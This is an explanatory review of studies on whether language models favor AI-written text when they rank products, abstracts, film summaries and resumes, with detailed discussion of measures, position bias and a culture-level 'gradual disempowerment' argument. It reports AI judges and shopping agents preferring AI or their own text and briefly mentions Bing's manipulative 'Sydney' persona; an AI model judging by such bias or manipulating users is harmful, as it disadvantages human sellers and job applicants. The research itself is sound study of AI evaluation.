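# Do language models favor AI-written content when they rank, judge and curate?

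## What is claimed, and how a preference for AI text is measured

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, choose among texts as well as write them. Suppose a shopper asks an assistant to pick between two descriptions of the same product, one by a person and one by a model that worked from the same list of features. *AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025) gave five models this choice. According to an early version of the study (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024, *AI-AI Bias*), the request stated that the client wants a decision and that the model has to choose one description even if the products hardly differ in function. When OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote the machine version, the five models chose it in 89% of pairs on average. People who compared such pairs without knowing who wrote what chose it in 36%.

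A gap like that could arise because the models favor machine prose in general, because each favors its own prose, or because the machine's description is better in some way that the people missed. The cause matters in practice because machines now make many choices.

An AI curator is any automated system that decides which of several items someone sees, which one scores higher or which one goes on to the next stage. Shopping is the most visible case at the end of 2026. In a Goldman Sachs survey cited in The Business Times' *Who picked this gift?* (2026), about 58% of Americans said they would use AI tools for their holiday shopping, up from 51% a year earlier. NPR's *What to know before using AI agents for Black Friday shopping* (2026) gives a similar figure, 59% of US shoppers, for the Black Friday weekend alone. Personal agents such as Meta's Muse and OpenAI's dots turn a budget and a few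 preferences into a shortlist. People mostly still make the final decision, so for now the agents influence purchases mainly through what they shortlist. In ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI opened to a limited group of US subscribers on 13 November, the agent searches, compares and pays, but the user approves every purchase, according to MediaNews' *OpenAI i Google pozwalają agentom AI płacić za zakupy w USA*. OpenAI had already dropped an earlier feature, Instant Checkout, and retailers said that people bought little inside ChatGPT, according to The Daily Upside's *Amazon Retires Shopping Chatbot Rufus, Handing Role to Alexa Instead*.

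Large language models (LLMs) already judge texts in advertising. In *A Systematic Investigation of Bias in Large Language Models for Advertising Relevance*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft describe a growing use of LLMs to judge how well an advertisement matches a search query. They found that changing the advertiser or the language could change the verdict. Developers also use LLM judges, models that score or compare answers in place of human raters, to rank other models and collect training data. Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) tested twelve such judges in seven languages in *PRIMEAPE*. Models can also select images, as when a shopper gives an assistant a photo of a pair of shoes and gets a similar pair back. The main case of models judging people is hiring, which Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, list among the decisions that firms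 may increasingly hand to AI.

### The argument about culture

Beyond unfair shortlists, Kulveit and colleagues worry about AI's effect on culture as a whole. They treat culture as a population of variants (ideas, practices, beliefs and works of art) that compete and spread according to how well they replicate. Until now every variant has needed human hosts. Recipes, crafts and ways of settling disputes spread partly because they helped the communities that kept them, and a variant that badly harmed its hosts tended to disappear when their community lost out to others. This undesigned safeguard has never worked perfectly, but it kept culture loosely tied to human welfare. The printing press and the video camera changed how culture spread, but people still did the reading, judging and retelling. On their account, AI is the first technology that could gradually replace people in all of those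 roles.

Once AI systems create, spread and select cultural works, they exert a selection pressure, meaning that they consistently choose and pass on some kinds of works more often than others, which changes each kind's share over time. Kulveit and colleagues expect this pressure to favor works that AI systems understand easily, transmit easily or benefit from. Many assistants doing separate small jobs could produce this result if they all had the same preference, even if none of them aimed at it.

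Producers would then adapt, and human creators might come to write mainly for machine readers. Retailers are already doing something similar. The Business Times describes their investment in "AI-engine optimisation", which includes arranging online catalogues so that an agent can read them easily. AI-made works also re-enter training data, so new models learn from what earlier ones produced. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of "Sydney", a moody and sometimes manipulative persona that surfaced in Microsoft's Bing Chat in early 2023. Users posted the conversations, newspapers wrote about them, and models from other companies now adopt the same persona after a few lines of prompting. Kulveit and colleagues call the actual harm in this case small. They also grant that a culture which AI mostly makes and curates for human readers is not obviously bad in itself, but they fear that people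 could no longer steer it.

The argument holds only if AI systems do much of the selecting, their choices differ from human choices in a consistent direction, these differences accumulate over many choices, and nobody pushes back hard enough to stop the process. Experiments with paired texts can test whether the choices differ consistently, and in particular whether they favor AI-made items, but they provide little evidence about the other conditions. *Memetic Capture* (Sahoo, 2026) restates the argument and separates three ways in which AI could displace people: in producing culture, in selecting it, and as the partners with whom people talk through their values. Paired choices concern only selection. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include only the feedback that makes matters worse and leave out conflict, mobilization and refusal. The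 objection is fair, and experiments on product descriptions cannot answer it.

Either the experimental premise or the conclusion could also hold without the other. Models with no preference for AI text might still favor text that is easy to parse, whoever wrote it, which would also be a selection pressure. If models do prefer AI text, readers might benefit where that text is clearer. Jan Kulveit is an author of both the culture argument and the product experiment, so independent tests of the premise are especially valuable.

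### Three explanations of the same choice

A shared preference for AI text is a model's tendency to choose AI-written over human-written material, whichever model wrote it. Self-preference is a model's tendency to favor its own output over other models' output. A model may also choose AI text because that text is better for the purpose, in which case a careful person would choose it too and the choice isn't biased. If GPT-4 prefers its own product description to the seller's, all three explanations fit equally well.

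Researchers can learn more by having several models write texts and having the same models choose between AI and human texts. The figures in this table are invented. Each cell gives the percentage of pairs in which the choosing model chose the AI text over the human one.

| Writer of the AI text | Model A chooses | Model B chooses | Model C chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Model B | 70 | 70 | 70 |
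| Model C | 60 | 60 | 60 |

Model A shows no self-preference here, because B and C pick A's text as often as A does. A picks its own text in 80% of pairs and the other models' text in 65% on average. If the models favored their own text, the values on the diagonal, where each model judges itself, would be higher (for example, 90, 80 and 70), with the other cells unchanged.

Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, writes this as an equation for the share *y* of pairs in which chooser *j* takes the text of writer *i*:

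*y*(*i*, *j*) = μ + *a*(*i*) + *b*(*j*) + γ·[*i* = *j*] + *e*(*i*, *j*)

μ is the general level, *a* is how attractive the writer's text is to every chooser, *b* is how far the chooser leans toward AI text in general, and *e* is noise. The bracket equals 1 when a model judges its own text and 0 otherwise, so γ is the own-model premium. In a full square table, γ equals the average of the diagonal minus the average of all other cells. For the invented table, this is 70 − 70 = 0 points. With the raised diagonal, it is 80 − 70 = 10 points.

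In the product-choice data from Laurito and colleagues, the diagonal, where chooser and writer are the same model, averages 78.8% and the other cells 77.5%, a premium of 1.3 points. To check whether chance could produce a premium this large, Żatuchin reassigned which chooser counts as "self" for each writer in all 120 possible ways, and 29 of them gave a premium at least as large. The test had an 80% chance of detecting a true premium of 4.5 points, so it could have missed a smaller one. Żatuchin runs a company that sells measurements of how AI engines describe brands, and states that the question bears on its business. The underlying counts are public.

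A shared preference for AI text and better AI text would both produce high values throughout such a table, with a diagonal that does not stand out. Separating the two explanations requires a comparison from outside the models, usually a panel of human readers. Models should choose AI text more often than the panel does if they share a preference for it, and at roughly the same rate if the text is better.

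Some material, such as code, can be checked objectively. *Style, Not Self* (2026) compares models' solutions to programming tasks, with a third model as a neutral judge. Claude Haiku chose its own code over DeepSeek's in 75.2% of cases, while Gemini, judging the same items, chose Claude's in 63.4%, a difference of 11.8 points. The effect hardly changed on tasks where both solutions passed the tests or both failed, so better code is an unlikely cause. Much of the effect came from a preference for documentation. When only one solution included a note explaining what the function does, Claude chose that solution 84% of the time. This preference also makes Claude a poor neutral judge of the other two models. With Claude as the judge, DeepSeek appeared to favor its own code and Gemini appeared to disfavor its own. How much of a preference counts as a model's own, rather than shared with other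 models, therefore depends on the choice of judge.

Mikhailov and colleagues compare a judge with both human annotators and unrelated control judges. They take the rate at which the judge favors answers from its own model or model family and subtract the rate at which human annotators favor those answers. They then subtract the same difference calculated for the control judges.

Authors do not always distinguish self-preference from shared preference. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that an LLM judge, shown only the stories themselves, gave every AI-written story perfect scores on several dimensions. The paper calls this self-preference, but shared preference fits better because some of those stories were by other models.

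### Rates, baselines and odds

Four measures recur in the literature. The right-hand column works them out for the opening case.

| Measure | Formula | Product example |
|---|---|---|
| Raw preference rate | *p* = AI texts chosen ÷ valid choices | 0.89 |
| Human baseline | *h* = the same rate for people who judge the same pairs blind | 0.36 |
| Excess preference | *p* − *h*, in percentage points | 53 points |
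| Odds ratio | [*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)] ÷ [*h* ÷ (1 − *h*)] | 8.09 ÷ 0.56 ≈ 14 |

Odds compare how often something happens with how often it does not. The models chose the AI description about eight times for every time they chose the human one (89 against 11). People chose it a little more than once for every two times they chose the human one (36 against 64). Dividing the models' odds by the people's odds gives about 14.

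The raw rate alone can be badly misleading, because people may have the same preference. Mikhailov and colleagues found that LLM judges chose the longer of two answers in 64.9% of comparisons. People chose it in 60.2%, so they share most of the judges' preference for length. The difference is 4.7 percentage points, and the odds ratio is about 1.2.

Excess preference is easier to read, but it treats all parts of the scale alike. A move from 50% to 60% and a move from 89% to 99% both add ten points, but the odds ratios are 1.5 and about 12, because in the second case the human text's share of wins falls from 11% to 1%. The odds ratio also shows the same size of difference whichever text's wins are counted, changing only from 14 to 1/14. A ratio of rates does not have this property. Laurito and colleagues report the rate at which humans chose the AI text divided by the rate at which the model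 did, 36 ÷ 89 = 0.40, which is a difference of about 2.5 times. Counting wins for the human text in the same choices gives 64 ÷ 11 ≈ 5.8.

Every measure except the raw rate depends on the human baseline, which is often the weakest number in a study. Laurito and colleagues used 13 research assistants in all, six for each kind of item, and call the test preliminary. The baseline also depends on how undecided answers are counted. In the 2024 version, the research assistants chose GPT-4's product description 59 times and the human one 138 times, and had no preference 17 times. The AI rate is 28% if the undecided answers are included in the total and 30% if they are excluded. The rate in the published version is 36%.

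Laurito and colleagues treat the human baseline as a rough upper limit on real quality, reasoning that any merit in the prose should sway people too. This is sensible, but people can fall for smooth machine prose, and a model may notice merits that they overlook. They concede in the 2024 version that LLMs might be "superhuman" shoppers. A model preference above the baseline is therefore good evidence that models and people choose differently, but weaker evidence that the models choose wrongly.

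### Position bias

Models often choose an option because of its place in the list. This position bias distorts every measure above. Laurito and colleagues illustrate it with a model that takes the first item in 80% of trials and, in the remaining 20%, picks the AI text nine times in ten. The model would choose the AI text in 80 + 18 = 98% of trials if that text always came first, and in 18% if it always came second. Experimenters therefore show each pair twice, with the order reversed, and average the results, which gives (98 + 18) ÷ 2 = 58% in this example.

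The average no longer rewards the text that happens to come first, but it badly understates the 90% taste. Habit picks the AI text half the time, so the share of trials that habit decides, *s*, contributes a coin toss:

observed rate = *s* ÷ 2 + (1 − *s*) × true rate

When *s* is 0.8, a 90% preference for AI text shrinks to 58%. A preference for human text shrinks in the same way, so a figure below 50% rises toward 50%.

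The 80% in the example is the share of trials that habit alone settles, which differs from a published first-item rate. The published rate counts every choice of the first item, including choices the model made on content, and in swapped pairs half of the content-based choices fall on the first item. A measured first-item rate of 80% therefore corresponds to an *s* of only 0.6, and a 90% taste would then appear as 66%.

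The compression is large in practice. Żatuchin used 27 runs from Laurito and colleagues that recorded which position the model chose, and separated the items where the model made the same choice in both orders from those where its choice depended on the order. The share that depended on order ranged from 8% to 84% across runs, with a median of 40%. Leaving those items out moved the preference rate by 14.5 points on average; Llama 3.1 70B's rate for its own product descriptions rose from 63% to 83%. This probably overcorrects, because order most easily changes the choice when a model's preference is weak, so the remaining items over-represent strong preferences. Żatuchin recommends recording the position in every trial and modelling the compression.

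Stronger models mostly show less position bias. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), the best performer, Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose the first text at a rate within 0.2 points of an even split, while the small Qwen 3 8B was 19.2 points away. Gemini 2.5 Flash, from the same family as Pro, was off by 12.5. Models can also favor the later text. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 gave order-dependent verdicts on 908 comparisons. It chose the second text in both orders in 794 of them and the first text in both orders in one. A model's verdicts can also change with the order even if it favors neither position on average. Mikhailov and colleagues found almost no overall position bias in Qwen3-32B, yet it kept only 68% of its verdicts when they swapped the order.

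### Perplexity

Perplexity is a measure of how unexpected a text is to a language model. A model reads word by word (strictly, in word fragments) and assigns a probability to each possible continuation. Suppose that after "She put the kettle" it gives "on" a probability of 1/2, then "the" 1/4, then "stove" 1/8. For *N* words,

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*N*)

The product of the three probabilities is 1/64, its cube root is 1/4, and the perplexity is 4. This means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words at each step. If the sentence puts the kettle on the "piano" instead, and the model gave that word a probability of 1/1000, the perplexity rises to 20.

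Models tend to write words to which they assign high probability, so a model's text usually has low perplexity for that model, and often for others trained on similar material. Low perplexity may therefore explain both kinds of preference. Żatuchin cites work by Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri in which LLM judges gave higher scores to low-perplexity text regardless of who wrote it. If low perplexity drives the choice, a model should favor its own text most and other models' text nearly as much, and people who write predictably should benefit too. Predictable prose may also be easier for people to read, so a link between perplexity and choice would not show whether the chosen text was better.

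## Experiments in which models choose products, papers and films

The product test is one of three experiments that Laurito and colleagues ran with the same five models. The design comes from research on hiring discrimination. In a Swedish study, employers received identical job applications under Swedish-sounding or Arab-sounding names, so any difference in their replies had to come from the name. Laurito and colleagues similarly tried to keep the item constant and vary only who wrote about it.

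The human texts were 109 product descriptions from an e-commerce site, the abstracts of 100 scientific papers and 250 film plot summaries from Wikipedia. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and three open-weight models (Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2.5 72B) each wrote a competing text for every item. The same five models then chose between the human and AI texts, giving 25 combinations of writer and chooser for each kind of item.

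### How far the facts stayed the same

For the products, GPT-4 extracted the features from the human description into a structured file, leaving out any sales prose. The writing model received only the title and this list. This keeps the facts fairly constant between the two descriptions, but GPT-4 decided what counted as a feature, and a model working from a list may cover the features more evenly than the seller did.

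For the papers, the model that wrote the abstracts received each paper's full text without its abstract. The first AI abstracts were two to three times as long as the human ones, so Laurito and colleagues added a word limit to the request, which made the lengths roughly equal. They describe no such limit for the product descriptions. Since LLM judges tend to choose the longer of two answers, length may account for part of the product result.

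The film experiment had the weakest control because the writing model received only a title and a year and had to summarize the plot from its training. All the films date from before 2013, so they were probably in the models' training data, but a model could still leave out half the plot or invent some of it. A preference for the AI summary may therefore come from its content as well as its style. Purpose matters too, because Wikipedia's editors write to recount a plot, while the choosing model had to recommend a film to buy.

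In the other two requests, the model had to choose between two products on a marketplace or between two papers for a literature review. Laurito and colleagues showed each model every pair in both orders, let it answer in its own words, and used a second query to extract its choice. They marked answers with no clear choice as invalid and left them out of the percentages.

### Models against human readers

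Human readers judged only the texts by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The table gives the published rates, with the models' rate averaged over all five choosers. The last two columns are calculated from these rates.

| Writer of the AI text | Item | People chose AI text | Models chose AI text | Excess preference | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Products | 36% | 89% | 53 points | 14 |
| GPT-4 | Papers | 61% | 78% | 17 points | 2.3 |
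| GPT-4 | Films | 58% | 70% | 12 points | 1.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | Products | 29% | 66% | 37 points | 4.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | Papers | 49% | 60% | 11 points | 1.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | Films | 57% | 56% | −1 point | 1.0 |

The results for products differ from those for papers and films, because people preferred the seller's own description while the models preferred the AI-written one. Żatuchin compared each model separately with the human readers, and all five chose the AI description more often than people did, by 26 to 59 percentage points.

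Readers preferred GPT-4's abstracts and plot summaries to the human-written ones, which somewhat surprised Laurito and colleagues, and models preferred them more strongly. With GPT-3.5's film summaries, the gap between models and people disappears. "Models favor AI text more than people do" is therefore a fair summary of five of the six comparisons, but the size of the difference varies. In some comparisons, models have a modestly stronger preference for AI text than people do, while in others they prefer AI text where people prefer human text.

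People and models both chose GPT-4's text more often than GPT-3.5's for all three kinds of item, although for films the people's rates differ by only one point. Some of what attracts the models is probably quality that people notice too. It is unclear why people resisted the product descriptions in particular. They may have learned to discount polished sales copy, which is less common in abstracts and plot summaries, but the experiment did not test this.

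### Thirteen readers

Laurito and colleagues used an online job board to recruit the research assistants whose choices produced the human rates. They tried to find people of diverse backgrounds, but the assistants were not actual shoppers or researchers looking for literature.

Each kind of item had only six readers, so one person's taste can greatly affect the average. If each reader gave a sixth of the answers, replacing one who chose the AI text 30% of the time with one who chose it 90% of the time would raise the average by ten points. That is most of the 12-point gap for GPT-4's film summaries and about a fifth of the gap for its product descriptions.

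The 2024 version counted readers' undecided answers in the total, which in one comparison lowered the human rate from 34% to 29% (94 of 322 answers). The models' rates leave out answers without a clear choice, so this widens the gap between the human and model rates. It is unclear from the body of the published article whether the human percentages still include undecided answers.

The figures of 29% and 34% imply that roughly one answer in seven was undecided. If the published rates include the same share of undecided answers, leaving them out changes the comparisons for GPT-4's texts as follows.

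| Item | People, as published | People, without undecided answers | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 36% | 42% | 89% |
| Papers | 61% | 71% | 78% |
| Films | 58% | 68% | 70% |

After correction, the product gap would remain very large, the gap for papers would shrink to about seven points, and the gap for films would almost disappear. The corrected rates are only an illustration, because the true share of undecided answers may differ between items, but they show that the product result is much more reliable than the other two.

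GPT-3.5's preference rates for films are also uncertain, because it gave no valid answer in 108 to 142 of the 500 trials for each writer. Żatuchin found several runs of the same test in the public records. When GPT-3.5 judged GPT-4's summaries, it chose the AI text in 54% of valid answers in a run with 22 invalid ones, 66% in a run with 94, and 70% in the run with 142, which produced the published rate. The published table of first-item rates lists 22 invalid answers for this model, so it seems to describe a different run. Using the 54% run would lower the five-model average for films by about three points. Repeated runs of the same test typically differed by only about one point.

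### The objection that models simply write well

In a letter to the journal, Yu and colleagues suggested that quality could explain the preference. If language models have learned patterns of communication that work, a model that favors those patterns may be responding to good writing. Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025) gave three answers in *Reply to Yu et al*.

They first defended the quality of the human texts, arguing that online sellers often hire professionals to write product descriptions, that researchers put great effort into their abstracts, and that many other sites reuse Wikipedia's text. This is reasonable in general, but it doesn't establish who wrote these 109 product pages. Readers clearly preferred the sellers' descriptions, which is better evidence that the descriptions were not poor.

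They also pointed out that their definition of bias already allows for good writing, because it counts only the part of the models' preference that exceeds the human one. This is true, but it makes the whole argument depend on the human baseline, which came from 13 readers. That baseline is strong enough to support the argument for products, but not for abstracts and films, where good writing explains at least part of the models' preference, since people also liked GPT-4's text.

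If "effective" writing doesn't have to work for people, one could say the result shows that models are better than people at communicating with AI agents. Kulveit and colleagues' third answer is that this is the risk they set out to study. A seller who writes well for human buyers would still lose sales to one who writes well for machines.

Much of the disagreement is about whether a description's style can be evidence about the product. Both descriptions are of the same product, so neither can be the better purchase. Kulveit and colleagues suggest a halo effect, in which familiar style improves the model's opinion of the goods, and they consider this a reasoning error. Someone who shares Yu's view could answer that a careful description may indicate a careful seller, and that a shopper who has to pick one offer may reasonably use that hint. The hint was more reliable when good prose took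 effort, but it is weak evidence of how a seller treats customers once any seller can get polished text from a model in seconds.

The experiments also don't show whether the models favor AI prose itself or penalize something in human prose. Earlier research found that language models make prejudiced judgments about people based on their dialect. AI prose contains few signs of dialect, class or ethnicity, so a model that penalizes those signs would choose AI text more often even if it had no preference for AI prose itself. Laurito and colleagues think both effects probably contribute. A test could compare AI text with human text after an editor has removed these signs, but they leave that test to others.

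### Whether each model favors its own text

The readers' choices help separate bias from quality, but they don't show whether the models share the same preferences or each favor their own prose. Żatuchin, whose company has a commercial interest in the answer, recalculated all 75 cells of the three tables from the public counts, which cover 21,828 valid trials, and every cell matched the published value. He then used the equation given earlier to estimate the own-model premium for each kind of item.

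| Item | Models judging their own text | Models judging other models' text | Own-model premium | 95% interval | Relabellings that do as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 78.8% | 77.5% | 1.3 points | −2.6 to 5.3 | 29 of 120 |
| Papers | 60.5% | 61.5% | −1.0 points | −4.6 to 2.7 | 89 of 120 |
| Films | 67.4% | 62.0% | 5.4 points | −1.3 to 12.1 | 8 of 120 |
| All three | – | – | 1.9 points | −0.8 to 4.6 | 17 of 120 |

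The last column gives the result of the relabelling test for each table. If a model's identity made no difference beyond its general leaning, the real assignment of "self" would not stand out among the 120 possible ones. For the pooled estimate, Żatuchin removed the writer and chooser averages from each table, combined what remained, and applied each assignment to all three tables together. Seventeen of the 120 assignments (14%) gave a premium at least as large as the real one, so chance could easily produce the pooled premium.

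An analysis that instead treats every trial as independent puts the pooled own-model effect 3.9 standard errors above zero, which would normally be very strong evidence. But the cells vary about four times as much as the randomness of individual trials can explain. A model may favor one writer's film summaries for reasons unrelated to who wrote them, and more trials with the same two models would only repeat that preference. Żatuchin therefore rightly treats the cell as the unit of evidence, since the question is about models and the study has only five.

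Position bias might also have hidden a preference for a model's own text. Order decided 72% of Llama 3.1 70B's choices about its own product descriptions, but only 26% of its choices about other models' descriptions. This made Llama seem to favor its own descriptions almost 20 points less than other models'. Among the items where it chose the same text in both orders, the difference was 2 points in favor of its own. Żatuchin could make this comparison only for Llama's and Mixtral's product descriptions and for GPT-4's abstracts and film summaries. On average, order decided about as many choices when a model judged its own text as when it judged another's.

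The pooled data had a 97% chance of detecting a true premium of 5 points and an 80% chance of detecting one of 3.4 points, but would probably miss much smaller ones. The film table is noisier and could reliably detect only premiums of at least 8.5 points, so a moderate own-model preference for films remains possible. Adding a few models would help about as much as adding many trials. For a true premium of 5 points in a single table, Żatuchin estimates that going from 200 to 3,000 trials per cell would raise the chance of detection from 66% to 85%, and that adding three models at 200 trials per cell would raise it to 86%.

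He also tested whether models from the same company favor each other. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 chose each other's text 2.2 points less often than expected from the writer and chooser averages. Each table has only two cells for this comparison, which is too few to support a conclusion, and the low value may be due to chance.

Another published table does show an own-model premium. Tan and colleagues gave four models a question with two passages, one found by a search and one written by a model. Żatuchin calculates a premium of 14.8 points from their results. Models also favored passages by other models of the same family by about as much. But a passage that a model writes from memory repeats information the model already has, so the model may choose the passage because its content matches that information. The same could apply to the films, where the writers also worked from memory and the premium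 was the largest of the three. However, the film premium may not be real, and Żatuchin does not draw this connection.

Whatever its exact size, the premium is small compared with the other effects. Within each table, the most and least popular writers differ by 18 to 26 points. All five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions in 77% to 95% of cases and GPT-3.5's in 55% to 76%. A seller who wants these models to choose their product would gain more from using a writer that is popular with all of them than from matching the buyer's model. Research on AI search engines also suggests that models share many preferences. Żatuchin cites Wu and colleagues, who derived rules for which web content Gemini, GPT and Claude favor and found that the three had 79% to 84% of the rules in common. Experiments with LLM judges give more mixed evidence of self-preference.

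### Sellers who rewrite their listings with AI

In a real shop, an assistant usually compares different products with different prices, ratings and positions on the page, rather than two descriptions of one product. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) comes closer to this situation by having Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash buy from a mock online shop. Two of the paper's authors work at the company MyCustomAI.

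For each product category, the buying model first made 200 purchases from a page of eight products, whose positions changed between trials. The researchers then picked one product at random from those that had sold at least once. A second model, such as GPT-4.1, acted as the seller's adviser and received a screenshot of the page, the product's features and the competitors' market shares. It wrote a new description meant to appeal more to the buying model, under instructions not to invent features or add irrelevant keywords. The researchers replaced the old description with the new one and repeated the 200 trials with the same arrangements of products, so that only the text differed.

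| Buying model | Average gain in market share | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.7 points | 1.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.6 points | 1.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.8 points | 1.4 |

The results behind these averages vary widely. In three quarters of the combinations of category and buying model, the new description made no statistically significant difference. A few combinations showed very large gains, such as 21.8 points for a mousepad with GPT-4.1 and 23.6 points for a phone cover with Gemini. A seller cannot count on a gain, but a rewrite costs almost nothing, so sellers still have a reason to try one.

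The gains are much smaller than those in the paired test. If a product started with an equal share of one in eight (12.5%), the average gain with GPT-4.1 would bring it to 18.1%, an odds ratio of about 1.6. The ratio for GPT-4's descriptions against the human baseline was 14. The comparison is rough, because the two ratios measure different changes and the actual starting shares varied. Still, it makes sense that prose matters less when a buyer can also go by price and ratings than in the paired test, where the prose was nearly all that differed.

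The gain may also have had little to do with AI authorship. The adviser knew which products were selling and wrote for a particular buyer, and a human copywriter with the same information might have done as well. The experiment didn't test this, and it had no human shoppers to show whether people would have liked the new descriptions too. The researchers acknowledge the missing human comparison and say they first wanted to establish a way of measuring agents. The result is good evidence that sellers can use AI to influence AI buyers, but weak evidence that models share a preference for AI text. The gain was largest when GPT-4.1 was the buyer, which might suggest self-preference if GPT-4.1 was also the adviser, but the difference from Gemini is well within the margin of error.

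Other features of the page had larger effects. The same researchers varied these features at random and estimated how each would change the chance of selection for a product that the model would otherwise choose 10% of the time.

| Change to the product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" tag | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Rating higher by 0.1 | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
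| "Overall pick" badge from the shop | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |

Position also mattered. For Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, moving a product from the second row to the first had about the same effect as halving its price. Instructing the models to ignore position barely reduced the effect. The shop controls both the layout and the badges, so it influences what an agent buys more than the seller's prose does. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* reports similar findings from a realistic web shop, where prices, ratings and psychological nudges changed agents' choices substantially and predictably. That experiment did not compare human and AI authorship either.

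The rewriting experiment changed one listing at a time. If all eight sellers used the same adviser, their gains might largely cancel out, since market shares add up to 100%. The researchers leave simultaneous rewriting to future work.

### What a preference is worth in money

A model could choose AI descriptions 89% of the time with only a very weak preference for them. If it finds the AI description slightly better in nine pairs out of ten and has no other reason to choose, it will take the AI description nine times out of ten. A discount of a few cents might reverse each of those choices. The human readers, unlike the models, could say that they had no preference.

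Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, developed a way to measure separately how strongly a cue affects a model's choice. They paired products with the same price, ratings and specifications, and added one sentence to the description of one of them, such as "Recommended by audio experts." They then raised the price of that product in steps of up to 26% and looked for the point at which a model chose it only half the time. The price increase at that point is what the sentence is worth to the model. The two products carried the sentence equally often and were listed first equally often. The audit covers 113,472 trials with seven models, on headphones and coffee machines.

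Six kinds of added text each won at least 95% of choices at equal prices, but the price premium needed to cancel their effect ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. For a pair of $100 headphones, that is $1.60 for the weakest text and $21.40 for the strongest. Choice rates can even rank the texts in the wrong order. One text said that 9 out of 10 buyers keep the product, while the rival's description said that 1 in 10 returns it. This text won fewer choices at equal prices than a warning that stock was low, but it took a larger premium to cancel.

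The results from Buecheler and colleagues change how one should read the paired experiments, although they did not test AI authorship. GPT-4's descriptions might be worth a fifth of the price to the choosing models or almost nothing, and a rate of 89% fits both. A preference worth 1% of the price would mostly decide between near-identical offers, while one worth 20% would make shoppers pay more or accept worse goods. Researchers could apply the method simply by giving one product the human description and the other the AI description, swapping them, and raising the price of the product with the AI text.

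### Newer models

The best-known figures on AI–AI bias come from models that most users no longer encounter, and no study appears to have repeated the three experiments with models released in 2025 or 2026. Żatuchin analyzed the original answers and says his findings do not extend to models released after 2024. The mock-shop experiment used models from 2025, but it tested rewriting for a known buyer and had no human baseline.

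In the published rates, the excess preference was higher when GPT-4 wrote the text than when GPT-3.5 did, rising from 37 to 53 points for products, from 11 to 17 for papers and from −1 to 12 for films. People also liked GPT-4's text more, but the models' preference increased by a larger amount. Two writing models from one company are too few to establish a trend, and the film and paper figures depend on the fragile human baseline. Still, the results give some reason to doubt that the gap will close by itself as models write better.

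## Experiments in which models screen job applications

In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) looked for a bias toward AI prose using 2,245 resumes that job seekers in 24 occupations had written on LiveCareer.com before AI writing tools were common. They changed only the executive summary, the short paragraph in which applicants introduce themselves. Nine models each read every resume with that paragraph removed and wrote a new summary.

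Each model then had to choose the stronger candidate from two summaries, its own and the applicant's. It was given no other part of the resume and no job description, and it could not declare a tie. Xu and colleagues left out the rest of the resume because it was identical in both versions, but this gives the AI summaries an advantage that they wouldn't have in a complete resume. In one published example, the applicant's summary mostly expresses a wish to work in customer service. GPT-4-turbo's version adds a degree from Ohio State University, fluency in English and Twi, and experience in education and healthcare, all taken from sections that the judging model wasn't given. A recruiter with only the two summaries would probably choose GPT-4-turbo's too.

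The writing models were asked for summaries of 30 to 80 words, roughly the range of the middle half of the human summaries. The human summaries kept their original lengths, from 3 to 1,216 words, so in about half of the pairs the human summary fell outside the range requested of the models. The order within each pair was random, which kept position bias from favoring either side overall. Testing each pair in both orders would also have shown how many choices depended on position.

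### Two measures of the preference

The first measure is the difference between two selection rates:

P(chosen | own summary) − P(chosen | other summary)

The model always chooses one of the two summaries, so the rates add up to 100%. A difference of 82 points is therefore a split of 91 to 9, and a difference of 0 is an even split. Eight of the nine models chose their own summary more often than the human one, in 63% to 99% of pairs (a difference of 26 to 98 points).

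The second measure tries to remove differences in quality with a regression:

log(odds that a summary wins) = β₁ · own + β₂ · style + β₃ · overlap

*Own* is 1 for the summary written by the judging model and 0 for the other. *Style* covers measurements such as word count, long words, emotional tone and pronoun use. *Overlap* stands for two scores of how closely the summary matches the rest of the resume. The regression compares the two summaries within each pair, so β₁ is the advantage that a model's own summary still has when all the measured features are equal. For GPT-4o, β₁ is 2.305, which corresponds to odds of about ten to one (*e*^2.305 ≈ 10). At those odds, GPT-4o would choose its own summary about 91% of the time and the other 9%, a lead of 82 points.

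The table gives the leads after these controls. The split and the last column are calculated from the published coefficients. In the last column, the model only polished the applicant's own summary and was told not to add or remove anything.

| Judging model | β₁ | Lead of its own summary | Split, own to human | Lead of its own revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.305 | 82 points | 91 to 9 | 49 points |
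| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.136 | 79 points | 89 to 11 | 69 points |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 2.092 | 78 points | 89 to 11 | 47 points |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.797 | 72 points | 86 to 14 | 64 points |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.653 | 68 points | 84 to 16 | 54 points |
| GPT-4-turbo | 1.616 | 67 points | 83 to 17 | 63 points |
| Mistral 7B | 0.575 | 28 points | 64 to 36 | 26 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.233 | 12 points | 56 to 44 | 3 points |
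| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.028 | −1 point | 49 to 51 | −6 points |

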